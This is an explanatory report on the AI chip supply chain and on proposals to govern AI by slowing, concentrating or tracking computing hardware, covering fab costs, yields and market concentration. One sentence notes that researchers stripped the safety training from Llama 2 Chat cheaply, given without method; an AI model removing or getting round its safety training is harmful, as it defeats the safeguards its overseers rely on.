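# The semiconductor supply chain and whether computing hardware can be slowed or concentrated to govern AI

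## How are AI chips made, and why would anyone govern AI through them?

Artificial intelligence systems such as chatbots and image generators run on AI chips, which are processors built to do many simple calculations in parallel. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American firm Nvidia, which evolved from chips for rendering graphics, and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs mainly for its own data centers. Making AI chips requires specialized firms in several countries, and some steps have only one supplier.

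If the most capable AI systems all need chips that only a handful of firms can make, governments might govern AI by governing the hardware. Some proponents of this approach want chips to improve more slowly. Others want to keep chipmaking or chip ownership concentrated, and still others want to track where chips are and limit how many anyone may use together. Whether these proposals could work depends on how firms make the hardware, what it costs and how fast it improves.

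### From a design file to a data center

*How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides chipmaking into design, fabrication and packaging. Designers turn a list of what the chip must do into an abstract model of the circuit's logic, then use electronic design automation (EDA) software to convert that model into a physical layout. They also simulate the circuit and check it for errors before manufacturing begins. Designing a leading chip takes at least a year, and designers tailor it to one manufacturing process using technical data from the factory. Most chip designers don't own a factory. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute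 Epoch AI.

A chip factory, or fab, costs many billions of dollars to build. It makes chips on wafers, which are discs of extremely pure silicon, usually 300 millimeters across. The fab receives the chip's layout as a set of photomasks, which work like stencils. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a photomask, and develop the coating so that a pattern of gaps remains. Etching then removes the material under the gaps. Other tools implant impurities that change how the silicon conducts electricity, polish the surface flat, and lay down the next layer. The cycle repeats until the wafer carries finished transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and then continues for the metal wiring that connects them.

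Chip fabrication takes hundreds of steps, and contamination or a faulty machine at any of them can ruin chips. Fabs watch their yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, because it directly affects profit. To print the finest patterns, fabs need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Slow data delivery limits even a fast processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which delivers data faster by stacking memory chips and wiring them together vertically. HBM is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that memory made up about half of what four leading American designers spent on chip components in early 2024, and around two-thirds by late 2025.

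Once the processors have been cut from the wafer and tested, TSMC mounts the good ones beside stacks of memory on a thin silicon layer full of dense wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that the industry still uses as aLabel for comparison, has one processor with six memory stacks around it. Packaging used to mean little more than a protective case with connectors. By late 2024 it had become the main bottleneck in AI chip production, and when TSMC expanded packaging capacity during 2025, memory became the bottleneck. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. The slowest step limits how fast output can grow, so a government that could restrict any one of these inputs could restrict the supply of finished chips.

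The last step is installing the chips in a data center. Technicians fit the chips onto boards, the boards into servers and the servers into racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes. Liquid has to carry the heat away from the chips, and large chillers outside the building expel it.

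### Counting compute

"Compute" is shorthand for computing power, and its basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a computing job in total FLOP. The biggest single jobs are training runs, in which a developer produces a model by using huge quantities of data to adjust its internal numbers, called weights. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference.

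A regulator who knows how many chips a developer has, and for how long, can calculate the largest training run that developer could have completed. For example, xAI's Grok 4 took around 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, assume that an H100 sustains 30 percent of its peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second in practice. At that rate, one H100 would need about 53,000 years to train Grok 4, and 100,000 of them would need a little over six months. Analysts compare different chips by stating their speed in H100-equivalents.

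Inference uses little computing power per request but a great deal in total. A single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, but popular services run many copies around the clock. Sastry and colleagues report an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 percent of its workload. Since the same chips can usually handle both training and inference, limiting chips to restrain training would also restrict everyday use.

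### Why chips, when AI also needs data and algorithms

More compute has reliably produced better models. The amount used for notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in the thirteen years before 2024, and researchers have fitted "scaling laws" that describe how a model's errors shrink as compute, data and model size grow. An important input isn't necessarily governable, but Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

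A cluster able to train a leading model is detectable because of its size. It needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment that is visible from above. When the paper appeared, this was mostly an argument, but outsiders have since put it into practice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes how analysts measure chillers and cooling towers in satellite images, infer the site's power capacity, check it against permits and company statements, and estimate the compute inside. By September 2026, the tracker covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. In November, Epoch AI's analysts published an estimate for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia.

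This is good evidence that data centers can be found when their owners don't try to hide them. It is weaker evidence for hidden ones, because Epoch AI discovers many sites through company announcements, news reports and social media posts. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that someone could put a data center underground or inside another industrial building. Overhead images also don't show who is renting the chips or what they are computing.

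Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Computing capacity that one person is using is also unavailable to anyone else. By contrast, once someone has published data or an algorithm, anyone can easily copy it, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A trained model is also a file, so if it is stolen or published, copies can spread that nobody can recall, and each runs on so little hardware that it is hard to find. This is one argument for regulators to act during training as well as after a model's release.

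Chips are also quantifiable, because inspectors can count them and each has a known speed, memory capacity and connection bandwidth. Researchers' talent has no comparable unit. Supply-chain concentration reinforces the other properties. If almost all leading-edge AI chips come out of one company's fabs, there are few places to count them and few sellers to instruct. The paper rates the inputs to AI, and the trained model that results, as follows.

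| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgments, and some will last longer than others. A chip will always be a physical object that its holder can withhold, but a determined rival could make today's market less concentrated. Large training runs would also become harder to detect if developers learned to split them efficiently across many small sites.

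The argument also covers only part of AI. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, far fewer than a leading chatbot. Other researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Controlling large clusters would affect neither case. Another reason for caution is that several of the authors worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious stake in how governments regulate AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call such suspicion healthy.

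### Slowing, concentrating and tracking

Discussions of hardware and AI often run together three aims that call for different policies and can fail separately.

Slowing means that hardware improves less each year than it otherwise would. It succeeds if the compute that a dollar buys grows more slowly for every major developer, and for long enough that safety research or lawmaking can partly catch up. A slowdown in only one country would mostly help another take the lead. Even if slowing fully succeeded, training compute would still grow a lot. IAPS cites an Epoch AI estimate that better chips account for only about 27 percent of the growth in training compute, against 40 percent for using more chips and 33 percent for longer training runs.

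Partly for that reason, proposals to slow AI through hardware usually target more than chip quality. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern identified fabs as the place to slow AI. Sastry and colleagues discuss an annual quota on the total AI compute that firms may produce, which would count additional chips as well as better ones. They expect it to raise prices, antagonize chipmakers and discourage investment in fabs, so that production could stay low for years after the quota ended. Their alternative is a government reserve that buys most leading chips at market price and releases them at a chosen pace. In one example, the reserve fills half of each order and holds the other half for at least six months. The chips lose value while in reserve, though renting them out for less risky work could recover some of the cost.

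Concentration can refer to the production of chips or to their ownership. Production stays concentrated as long as no firm beyond the reach of the governments concerned can make competitive chips in volume. Ownership stays concentrated as long as most AI compute belongs to few enough companies, at few enough sites, for inspectors to watch. TSMC could remain the only important chip manufacturer while its customers resold chips to ten thousand buyers, which would leave production concentrated but not ownership. A joint international laboratory, which its supporters call a "CERN for AI" after the European physics center, would concentrate ownership without changing who makes the chips. Either kind of concentration gives someone leverage over AI, but it slows AI only if they use that leverage.

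Tracking and capping start with the chips that exist. A government might keep a registry of them, make cloud companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute, or require chips to be designed so that each can connect at high speed to only a limited number of others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have monitors follow chips from memory production and logic fabrication to server assembly. Tracking works if there are too few uncounted chips for a dangerous training run. For a cap to work, the authorities must also be able to stop a forbidden run before it finishes.

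That standard is hard to meet. Epoch AI estimated that customers had received roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, and xAI trained Grok 4 on about 100,000. If a registry lost track of one percent of the world's stock, or about 150,000 H100-equivalents, and the missing chips ended up together, they would be more than enough to train a leading model of that year.

The aims can also conflict. If progress at the leading edge stalls, firms a generation behind can catch up more easily, and production may become less concentrated. Denying chips to a country gives it a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, and Sastry and colleagues warn that this could eventually weaken everyone's ability to govern AI through compute.

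They also acknowledge harms. The privacy risk comes mainly from tracking, because records of who computes what can expose personal information and trade secrets, and a central store of those records would attract spies. The economic damage would come from higher chip prices and from paperwork, which would reach more ordinary firms as their use of compute grew past a fixed threshold. They worry most about the misuse of power. Hackers could seize a remote off-switch built into chips, or a government could use it for its private ends, and an oppressive regime could gain control of a single world laboratory.

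Their main safeguard is to keep the rules narrow. By their estimate, data-center AI chips made up less than one percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips in 2022, so rules could in principle leave phones, laptops and game consoles alone. They admit that this boundary may not hold, because no known technical law prevents someone from linking many gaming GPUs to train a model, with some loss of performance. If that became practical, governments might have to rely more on tools other than compute.

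## Why does a leading-edge chip factory cost so much?

The case for governing AI through chips depends on there being few chipmakers. There are few because a leading-edge factory now costs more than $20 billion, takes years to build and pays for itself only if it runs near full capacity. A company with half its rival's sales needs much the same machines and research, so each of its chips costs more to make.

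### What the money buys

Most of the money goes to machines. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a typical factory as holding 1,200 tools that each cost millions of dollars and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment. Three of the building's four levels support the clean room, where the air can hold only a thousandth as many particles as the air in a hospital operating room, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors*, a 2023 overview. Construction takes three to five years and 6,000 workers.

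Lithography alone can cost a fab billions of dollars. One scanner, the machine that projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, costs around $200 million and takes about 30 seconds to pattern one layer, according to IET's *The price of independence*. Running nonstop, it could pattern about 86,000 layers a month. A fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month, each with twenty layers that need such a machine, would have a million layers to pattern every month. That would take 12 scanners, at a total cost of $2.4 billion. The fab would also have to buy the tools that etch, coat, polish and inspect the wafers.

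Tools and equipment account for $14 billion of the $22.6 billion budget for a fab TSMC has proposed in Brazos County, Texas, and buildings and other property account for the rest. The budget is part of TSMC's November 2026 application for a local tax break. *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company would buy most of the equipment in 2030, the year before production starts. The fab would use a "2-nanometer" process or a newer one. These labels once gave the size of the smallest feature on a chip, but now they only name generations of manufacturing, with smaller numbers for newer ones. TSMC hasn't committed to the project. *TSMC-Planungen* (WinFuture, 2026) reports that the company calls the tax break essential to its decision and could expand in Arizona instead.

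Wages are small compared with the cost of the fab itself. *台積電擬砸226億美元 德州再建2奈米廠* (羅, 2026) reports that TSMC's planned Texas fab would employ at least 2,099 people at an average of $133,000 a year, or about $280 million a year in total. Spread over five years, the fab's $22.6 billion cost would be about $4.5 billion a year, sixteen times as much, so a country can't become a leading chipmaker just by offering cheap labor.

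### Rock's law and what it leaves out

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited Arthur Rock, an early Intel investor, with the observation that the cost of chipmaking equipment doubles about every four years. This pattern, now called Rock's law, also fits the cost of whole fabs. Potter (2024), in *How to Build a $20 Billion Semiconductor Fab*, puts that cost at $4 million in the early 1970s and up to $25 billion today, a doubling about every four years.

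Fab costs doubled about every three years until the late 1990s, but have doubled about every seven years since. The table compares reported costs with the predictions of Rock's law from 1998 onward. The figures up to 2010 come from *Slowing Moore's Law*, the essay in which Gwern identified fabs as the place to slow AI. The Samsung figure comes from Community Impact's *Texas comptroller records show Taylor ISD Chapter 313 agreement is for $17B* (2021).

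| Year | Factory | Reported cost | Cost under Rock's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Typical new fab | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2004 | Typical new fab | $2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 2007 | Typical new fab | $3 billion | $7.1 billion |
| 2010 | Typical new fab | $5 billion | $12 billion |
| 2021 | Samsung's planned Texas fab | $17 billion | $81 billion |
| 2026 | TSMC's proposed Texas fab | $22.6 billion | $192 billion |

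These prices are in each year's dollars. After adjusting for inflation, the rise since 1998 is roughly sevenfold. The comparison is rough because fabs differ in size and companies sometimes announce several buildings as one. TSMC was already planning a fab for more than $26 billion in 2015. *TSMC's next US chip plant could land in Sherman* (Wang, 2026) provides a better check on the latest figure. It describes an unnamed manufacturer's proposal to build two fabs in another Texas city for $45 billion, almost exactly the Brazos County price per fab. Gwern thought a single fab might pass $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s, but so far only whole campuses have done so. TSMC's Arizona site, where the company broke ground on a fifth fab on December 4, 2026, has a total budget of $265 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

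The journalist Philip Ross, whom Gwern quotes, noticed as early as 2003 that Rock's law no longer held for fabs. Under that law, a fab should have cost $10 billion by then, but the research firm VLSI Research put the actual cost at $2 billion, the same as in the late 1990s. Fabs had also become more productive, handling 40 to 50 wafers an hour instead of 20.

Ross also thought that people should judge a fab by the value of what it produces rather than by its cost. A $100 billion fab would be a good investment if its transistors were cheap enough to undercut those from a $10 billion fab. He added that someone would have to raise the money, perhaps a coalition of companies or continents. Ross was right that an expensive fab can make cheap chips, but very few companies could build the one he imagined, so chips can get cheaper while the number of producers falls.

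### The cost of an empty fab

A $20 billion fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month makes 3 million wafers in five years. To recover the construction cost in that time, its owner must earn about $6,700 per wafer beyond the cost of materials, electricity and wages. If orders fill only half the capacity, the fab makes 1.5 million wafers, and the owner must earn about $13,300 on each.

Investors also expect a return on their money. A return of 10 percent a year raises the charge on each wafer in the full fab from $6,700 to about $8,800. Delays raise it further, because the owner pays for the tools before selling any chips.

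Suppose customers want 50,000 wafers a month in total. One company can serve them all from one full fab. If two companies each build a fab of that size and split the orders, both have the higher cost per wafer. Prices can fall a long way as they compete for each other's customers, because once a fab exists, its owner gains from any order that pays more than the extra cost of filling it. An established chipmaker with a paid-off fab can therefore sell at prices that would ruin a newcomer still repaying its loans.

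This is a large part of why most chip companies stopped making their own chips. A contract manufacturer, or foundry, such as TSMC can keep its tools busier than any one chip company could, because it combines orders from companies whose sales rise and fall at different times. It can also spread research costs across them. Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025) reports that TSMC typically spends 30 to 50 percent of its revenue on buildings and equipment. In July 2026 the company raised its forecast for that year's spending to as much as $64 billion, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026).

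A chipmaker commits this money long before it knows how many chips it will sell or how many will work. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) describes each new generation of manufacturing as a bet of tens of billions of dollars in which challengers can overtake established firms. Even a rich company can misjudge the market. In 2011, Intel began building an Arizona fab projected to cost more than $10 billion, then stopped work in January 2014 after completing about $1 billion of construction.

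### How defects set the price of a chip

Buyers pay only for working chips, so the sale of those chips has to cover the cost of the whole wafer. When the chips are large, fewer than half may work. Nvidia's H100 processor measures 814 square millimeters, close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A 300-millimeter wafer has the area of about 87 such chips, but only about 63 whole ones fit because the chips are rectangular and the wafer is round.

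A simple model gives the share that come out perfect:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Here A is the chip's area in square centimeters and D is the average number of defects per square centimeter. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, an 8.14-square-centimeter chip has 0.814 defects on average. If defects land at random, the chance of having none is exp(−0.814), or 44 percent, which gives about 28 perfect chips per wafer. A one-square-centimeter chip, closer to the size of a phone processor, would have a 90 percent chance of being perfect on the same wafer. In practice defects tend to cluster, so they spoil somewhat fewer chips than the model predicts.

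TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices. The table assumes a round $20,000, and the costs rise or fall in proportion.

| Defects per square centimeter | Perfect share | Perfect chips per wafer | Cost of each perfect chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 42 | $480 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 28 | $715 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 12 | $1,600 |
| 0.4 | 4% | 2.4 | $8,200 |

Manufacturers can still sell many of the imperfect chips, because an AI processor consists largely of identical computing blocks and defective ones can be switched off. The H100 design has 144 of these blocks, but Nvidia sells it with 132 or fewer turned on. If the blocks take up three-quarters of the chip, only a defect in the remaining quarter makes it worthless. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about 51 of the 63 chips are then fit to sell, and the cost of each sellable chip falls from $715 to about $390.

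Making the processor accounts for very little of the price of an AI chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Memory and packaging cost more than the processor itself, and the price also includes Nvidia's profit. A rise in wafer prices that would badly hurt a maker of cheap phones would therefore hardly change the price of an AI chip.

### Learning by making

New manufacturing processes start out with many defects. Engineers reduce them by tracing each kind to a particular machine, chemical or setting, and processing more wafers gives them more evidence. Cutting defects from 0.2 to 0.1 per square centimeter more than doubles the number of perfect H100-sized chips from the same factory.

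Economists describe this kind of improvement with an experience curve, in which the cost of making something falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If costs fall 20 percent with each doubling, a company that has made four times as many units as its rival is two doublings ahead and has costs 36 percent lower.

Gwern's essay cites a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues that found experience curves in about sixty products and technologies. The essay also describes Julian Bigelow, an engineer on one of the first electronic computers, who needed thousands of reliable vacuum tubes. Manufacturers charged extra for tubes they said would last longer, but Bigelow found that these were often less reliable than ordinary tubes from large production runs.

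The curves don't prove that making more lowers costs. Total output and technical knowledge both grow with time, and a latecomer can benefit from much of the knowledge without having made anything. Toolmakers also carry lessons from one customer to the next. But a chipmaker has to adjust the machines to work with one another, and some of that knowledge stays local. *대만 TSMC, 내년 4월 '1.4나노 반도체' 시험생산...6개월 단축* (권, 2026) reports that ASML and two other major toolmakers are expanding near TSMC's new plants in the Taiwanese city of Taichung because the chipmaker and toolmakers must develop the newest processes together.

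### Moore's law needs ever more research

A fab also needs a manufacturing process, and developing one is another cost that doesn't fall when sales do. The industry's schedule for new processes came from Gordon Moore, who predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year and in 1975 changed this to every two years (Mollick, 2006). His prediction, known as Moore's law, held for decades because companies kept spending more to meet it.

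Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the 2017 working-paper version, they divided the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the average earnings of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density grew at a steady 35 percent a year. Each researcher's contribution to that growth therefore fell by 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years.

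The size of the rise depends on which research spending is counted. When Bloom and colleagues count only the share of each company's research that its patents suggest was about semiconductors, the rise is 8-fold. Their broadest measure gives 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, but most of that reflects Intel's own growth, since in 1971 it was a tiny company with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending.

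Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the paper, questions whether the finding is surprising. Chips had become about 32 million times denser, and doubling that density is a much larger step than doubling the density of 1970, so there is little reason to expect the same number of people to manage it. This is a fair criticism of economic models that assume constant research yields constant percentage growth. But a chipmaker still has to pay for the researchers, and it needs more sales to do so.

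### From twenty producers to three

About 20 companies made chips at 130 nanometers, the leading generation around 2001, according to a 2012 count that Gwern's essay reproduces. A decade later, five made them at 22 or 20 nanometers. Today only TSMC, Samsung and Intel have processes at or near the leading edge. TSMC plans to start volume production of its 1.4-nanometer generation in 2028, and Samsung aims for 2029.

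Companies usually stopped making leading-edge chips when they declined to pay for the next generation of factories. The head of GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that took over AMD's factories, estimated in 2017 that a 7-nanometer fab would cost $10 billion to $12 billion and a 5-nanometer one $14 billion to $18 billion. The next year GlobalFoundries gave up on 7 nanometers and kept selling older kinds of chips. Such a company can last a long time, because cars and appliances don't need the newest transistors and its factories are already paid for. But it no longer learns from working on the newest process, so returning to the leading edge gets harder with each generation.

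Leading-edge fabs also have fewer customers than they used to. Designing a complex chip for a 14-nanometer process would cost $200 million to $500 million, according to a 2012 estimate in Gwern's essay, and only products that sell in huge numbers or at very high prices can recover that. Fewer designs mean less work for a second or third fab.

TSMC's spending would make it hard for a rival to catch up. A company with $20 billion in annual sales that put half of it into factories would need more than two years to pay for one fab like the one in Brazos County. A smaller firm could spend less than TSMC and stay competitive, since much of TSMC's $64 billion goes to making more chips and the smaller firm could build fewer fabs, but it would still need to develop each manufacturing process. Samsung and Intel have kept going partly because they earn money from other products, and governments now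 help as well. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $52.7 billion for chip manufacturing, research and training.

A newcomer may need more than money to build a leading-edge factory. TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s giant Texas chip factory just got a $16.8 billion commitment* reports that Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla have committed that sum to a factory called Terafab, which could eventually cost $119 billion. The first commitment is less than the price of TSMC's proposed fab. In October 2026 TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, confirmed that TSMC was in talks with Terafab, and said that TSMC would have to run any Texas plant of its own. Musk is one of the world's richest men, so if he is looking to TSMC for help, it is probably because his companies lack experience.

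### Are transistors still getting cheaper?

For decades, each new process paid for itself by halving the cost of a transistor, because a finished chip cost about the same as before but had twice as many transistors. The Stanford review shows data from Qualcomm, a designer of phone chips, in which the cost per transistor follows this pattern from 2004 to 2012 and then levels off.

Qualcomm owns no leading-edge fabs, so its costs are largely the prices that foundries charge. Those costs could have leveled off because manufacturing stopped getting cheaper, or because the remaining foundries faced less competition and kept more of the savings. Manufacturing is probably at least part of the reason. TSMC expects its 1.4-nanometer process to fit a little over 20 percent more logic into the same area than its 2-nanometer process does. If a wafer also costs 20 percent more to make, each transistor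 costs almost as much as before. When each generation doubled the density, a wafer could cost 50 percent more and a transistor would still be 25 percent cheaper.

So transistors are probably getting cheaper slowly, if at all. Customers still have a reason to buy the newest ones, because TSMC also promises 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. A data center that can't get more electricity could then do more computing with the supply it has. Better chip designs and simpler number formats can also make computing cheaper, even if the cost per transistor doesn't fall.

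### Could smaller fabs compete?

A small leading-edge fab could not compete on cost in an open market. At 500 wafers a month, with the same twenty layers as before, its $200 million scanner would sit idle almost 90 percent of the time, and so would many other tools. Even if the whole fab cost only $3 billion, each wafer's share of that cost over five years would be $100,000, compared with $6,700 in the large fab.

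Gwern uses this to answer the objection that regulating fabs would move chipmaking to smaller, more scattered factories. Gwern argues that the advantages of size are too great for that to happen, and that if it did, chips would become more expensive and improve more slowly, which is what the regulator wanted.

A new technology could weaken the first part of that argument. The American start-up Substrate is developing a form of X-ray lithography that it hopes will be much cheaper than ASML's machines. It has applied for tax breaks on a Texas fab that would open in 2030, according to CoStar's *California firm seeks tax breaks to build semiconductor plant in Texas*. The savings will remain unproven until Substrate sells chips in volume.

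The second part is weaker because AI chips are so valuable. Suppose the small fab also has four times as many defects as the large one, or 0.4 per square centimeter. It could still sell about 28 H100-sized chips from each wafer by switching off damaged blocks, and each chip would carry about $3,600 of the fab's cost. No phone maker would pay that, but a government or an AI company that couldn't buy chips elsewhere might. At 500 wafers a month, the fab would produce 168,000 processors a year, enough to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about four months. Its owner would still have to develop the process, buy the lithography machines and find enough high-bandwidth memory, all of which are much harder than covering the cost of a wafer.

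## How concentrated is each step of the supply chain?

Only three companies still make chips at or near the leading edge, but fabrication is just one step, and the number of suppliers varies a lot from step to step. Economists measure a market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of every supplier's percentage share. A market with one supplier scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. Squaring the shares gives the largest suppliers extra weight. A company with 90 percent of a market contributes 8,100, and its rivals add at most 100, however they divide the other 10 percent.

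US antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, so 1,800 corresponds to between five and six.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the index for the AI supply chain from minerals to finished models, with figures as of July 2026.

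| Step | Largest share | Index | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
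| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu argues that public debate about competition in AI wrongly focuses on a few AI developers, whose market is the least concentrated in the supply chain, and that antitrust law can do little about the other steps. A regulator can block a merger between two American cloud companies, but it can't create a second maker of EUV machines.

The figure for AI models is the least reliable. It comes from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. Its users probably spread their requests across more companies than most developers do, so the true index could be much higher.

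### Taiwan's 92 percent

For leading-edge fabrication, Akimitsu gives Taiwan's share, 92 percent, instead of an index. The paper lists this among 2025 market figures, but it matches a number that SIA, the American chip industry's trade association, published in 2021. The SIA figure covered factory capacity below 10 nanometers, and South Korea held the other 8 percent.

Taiwan's share was lower in later counts. Boston Consulting Group put Taiwan at 69 percent and South Korea at 31 percent for 2022, according to the research firm TrendForce. That count left out Intel because its best process at the time was still classed as 10-nanometer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*. In 2023, TrendForce put Taiwan's share of 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer chips at 80 percent and expected it to fall to 66 percent by 2026, the Taipei Times (2023) reported.

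So the 92 percent figure for Taiwan's share is out of date. The German broadcaster DW reports that TSMC makes over 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC's share and Taiwan's have started to differ because the company has been mass-producing 4-nanometer chips in Arizona since early 2025, according to The Hilltop (2026). But even the lowest of these estimates, 66 percent, leaves fabrication highly concentrated. Squaring that share adds about 4,400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration.

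Measured concentration depends at least as much on how the analyst defines the market as on the year. TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC had 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares put the concentration index at about 5,300. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) also counts packaging and testing firms and forecasts a 44 percent share for TSMC in 2026, which would add only about 1,900 to the index. Neither figure describes AI chips well, because both markets include older kinds of chips that many factories can make.

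### Who holds each chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can deny the product to others. That power depends on how long the others would need to find a replacement, which the index does not measure. The times below are rough estimates for well-funded buyers who lose their current supplier.

| Step | Holder | Government with direct authority | Time to replace |
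|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | More than ten years |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Three to five years for one fab, longer to match TSMC's volume |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | One to three years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix and Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States | Two to five years |
| Gallium | Chinese refiners | China | A few years |

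ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use EUV for volume production until about 2019. A rival today would know that the method works, but it would need suppliers of comparable mirrors and light sources. ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss and its light sources from its own plant in California, so Germany and the United States have some leverage too.

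The Dutch government also has authority over machines that customers already own. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, reported that ASML needed Dutch government approval to repair certain machines in China or supply parts for them. A fab that loses its service contract can keep running at first, but its tools gradually wear out.

TSMC has competitors that could take over some of its work, but they lack its volume. Intel and Samsung both released products made on 2-nanometer processes in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Samsung's contract chipmaking revenue was $3.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with TSMC's $40.2 billion, according to 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026), so doubling Samsung's output would replace about a twelfth of TSMC's.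 Customers would also have to redesign their chips for the new factory's process.

Memory has replaced packaging as the bottleneck in AI chip production, even though packaging's concentration index is twice as high, because TSMC could add packaging capacity faster than the memory makers could add theirs. The memory makers' main new factories won't open until 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). A higher concentration index therefore doesn't reliably show which step limits production.

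Memory also shows the value of having a second and third supplier. SK hynix had signal problems with HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, and customers took longer than planned to approve it. Samsung had started shipping its own version in February 2026. Between the first and second quarters, SK hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 58 to 50 percent while Samsung's rose from 21 to 33 percent, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026). Most second-quarter sales were still of the previous generation, so the delay explains only part of the shift.

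The investment firm Bernstein estimates from export statistics that Samsung overtook SK hynix in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) revenue in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Buyers of EUV machines, by contrast, have no second supplier to switch to.

These shifts lowered the memory index from about 4,250 to 3,900 in one quarter but did not reduce dependence on South Korea. Counting SK hynix and Samsung as one supplier, because one government has authority over both, raises the index to about 7,100. The index for new leading AI models rises even more when they are grouped by country instead of by developer. Akimitsu puts it at about 490 by developer in 2025 and about 5,500 by country in 2026, because nearly all of these models come from the United States or China.

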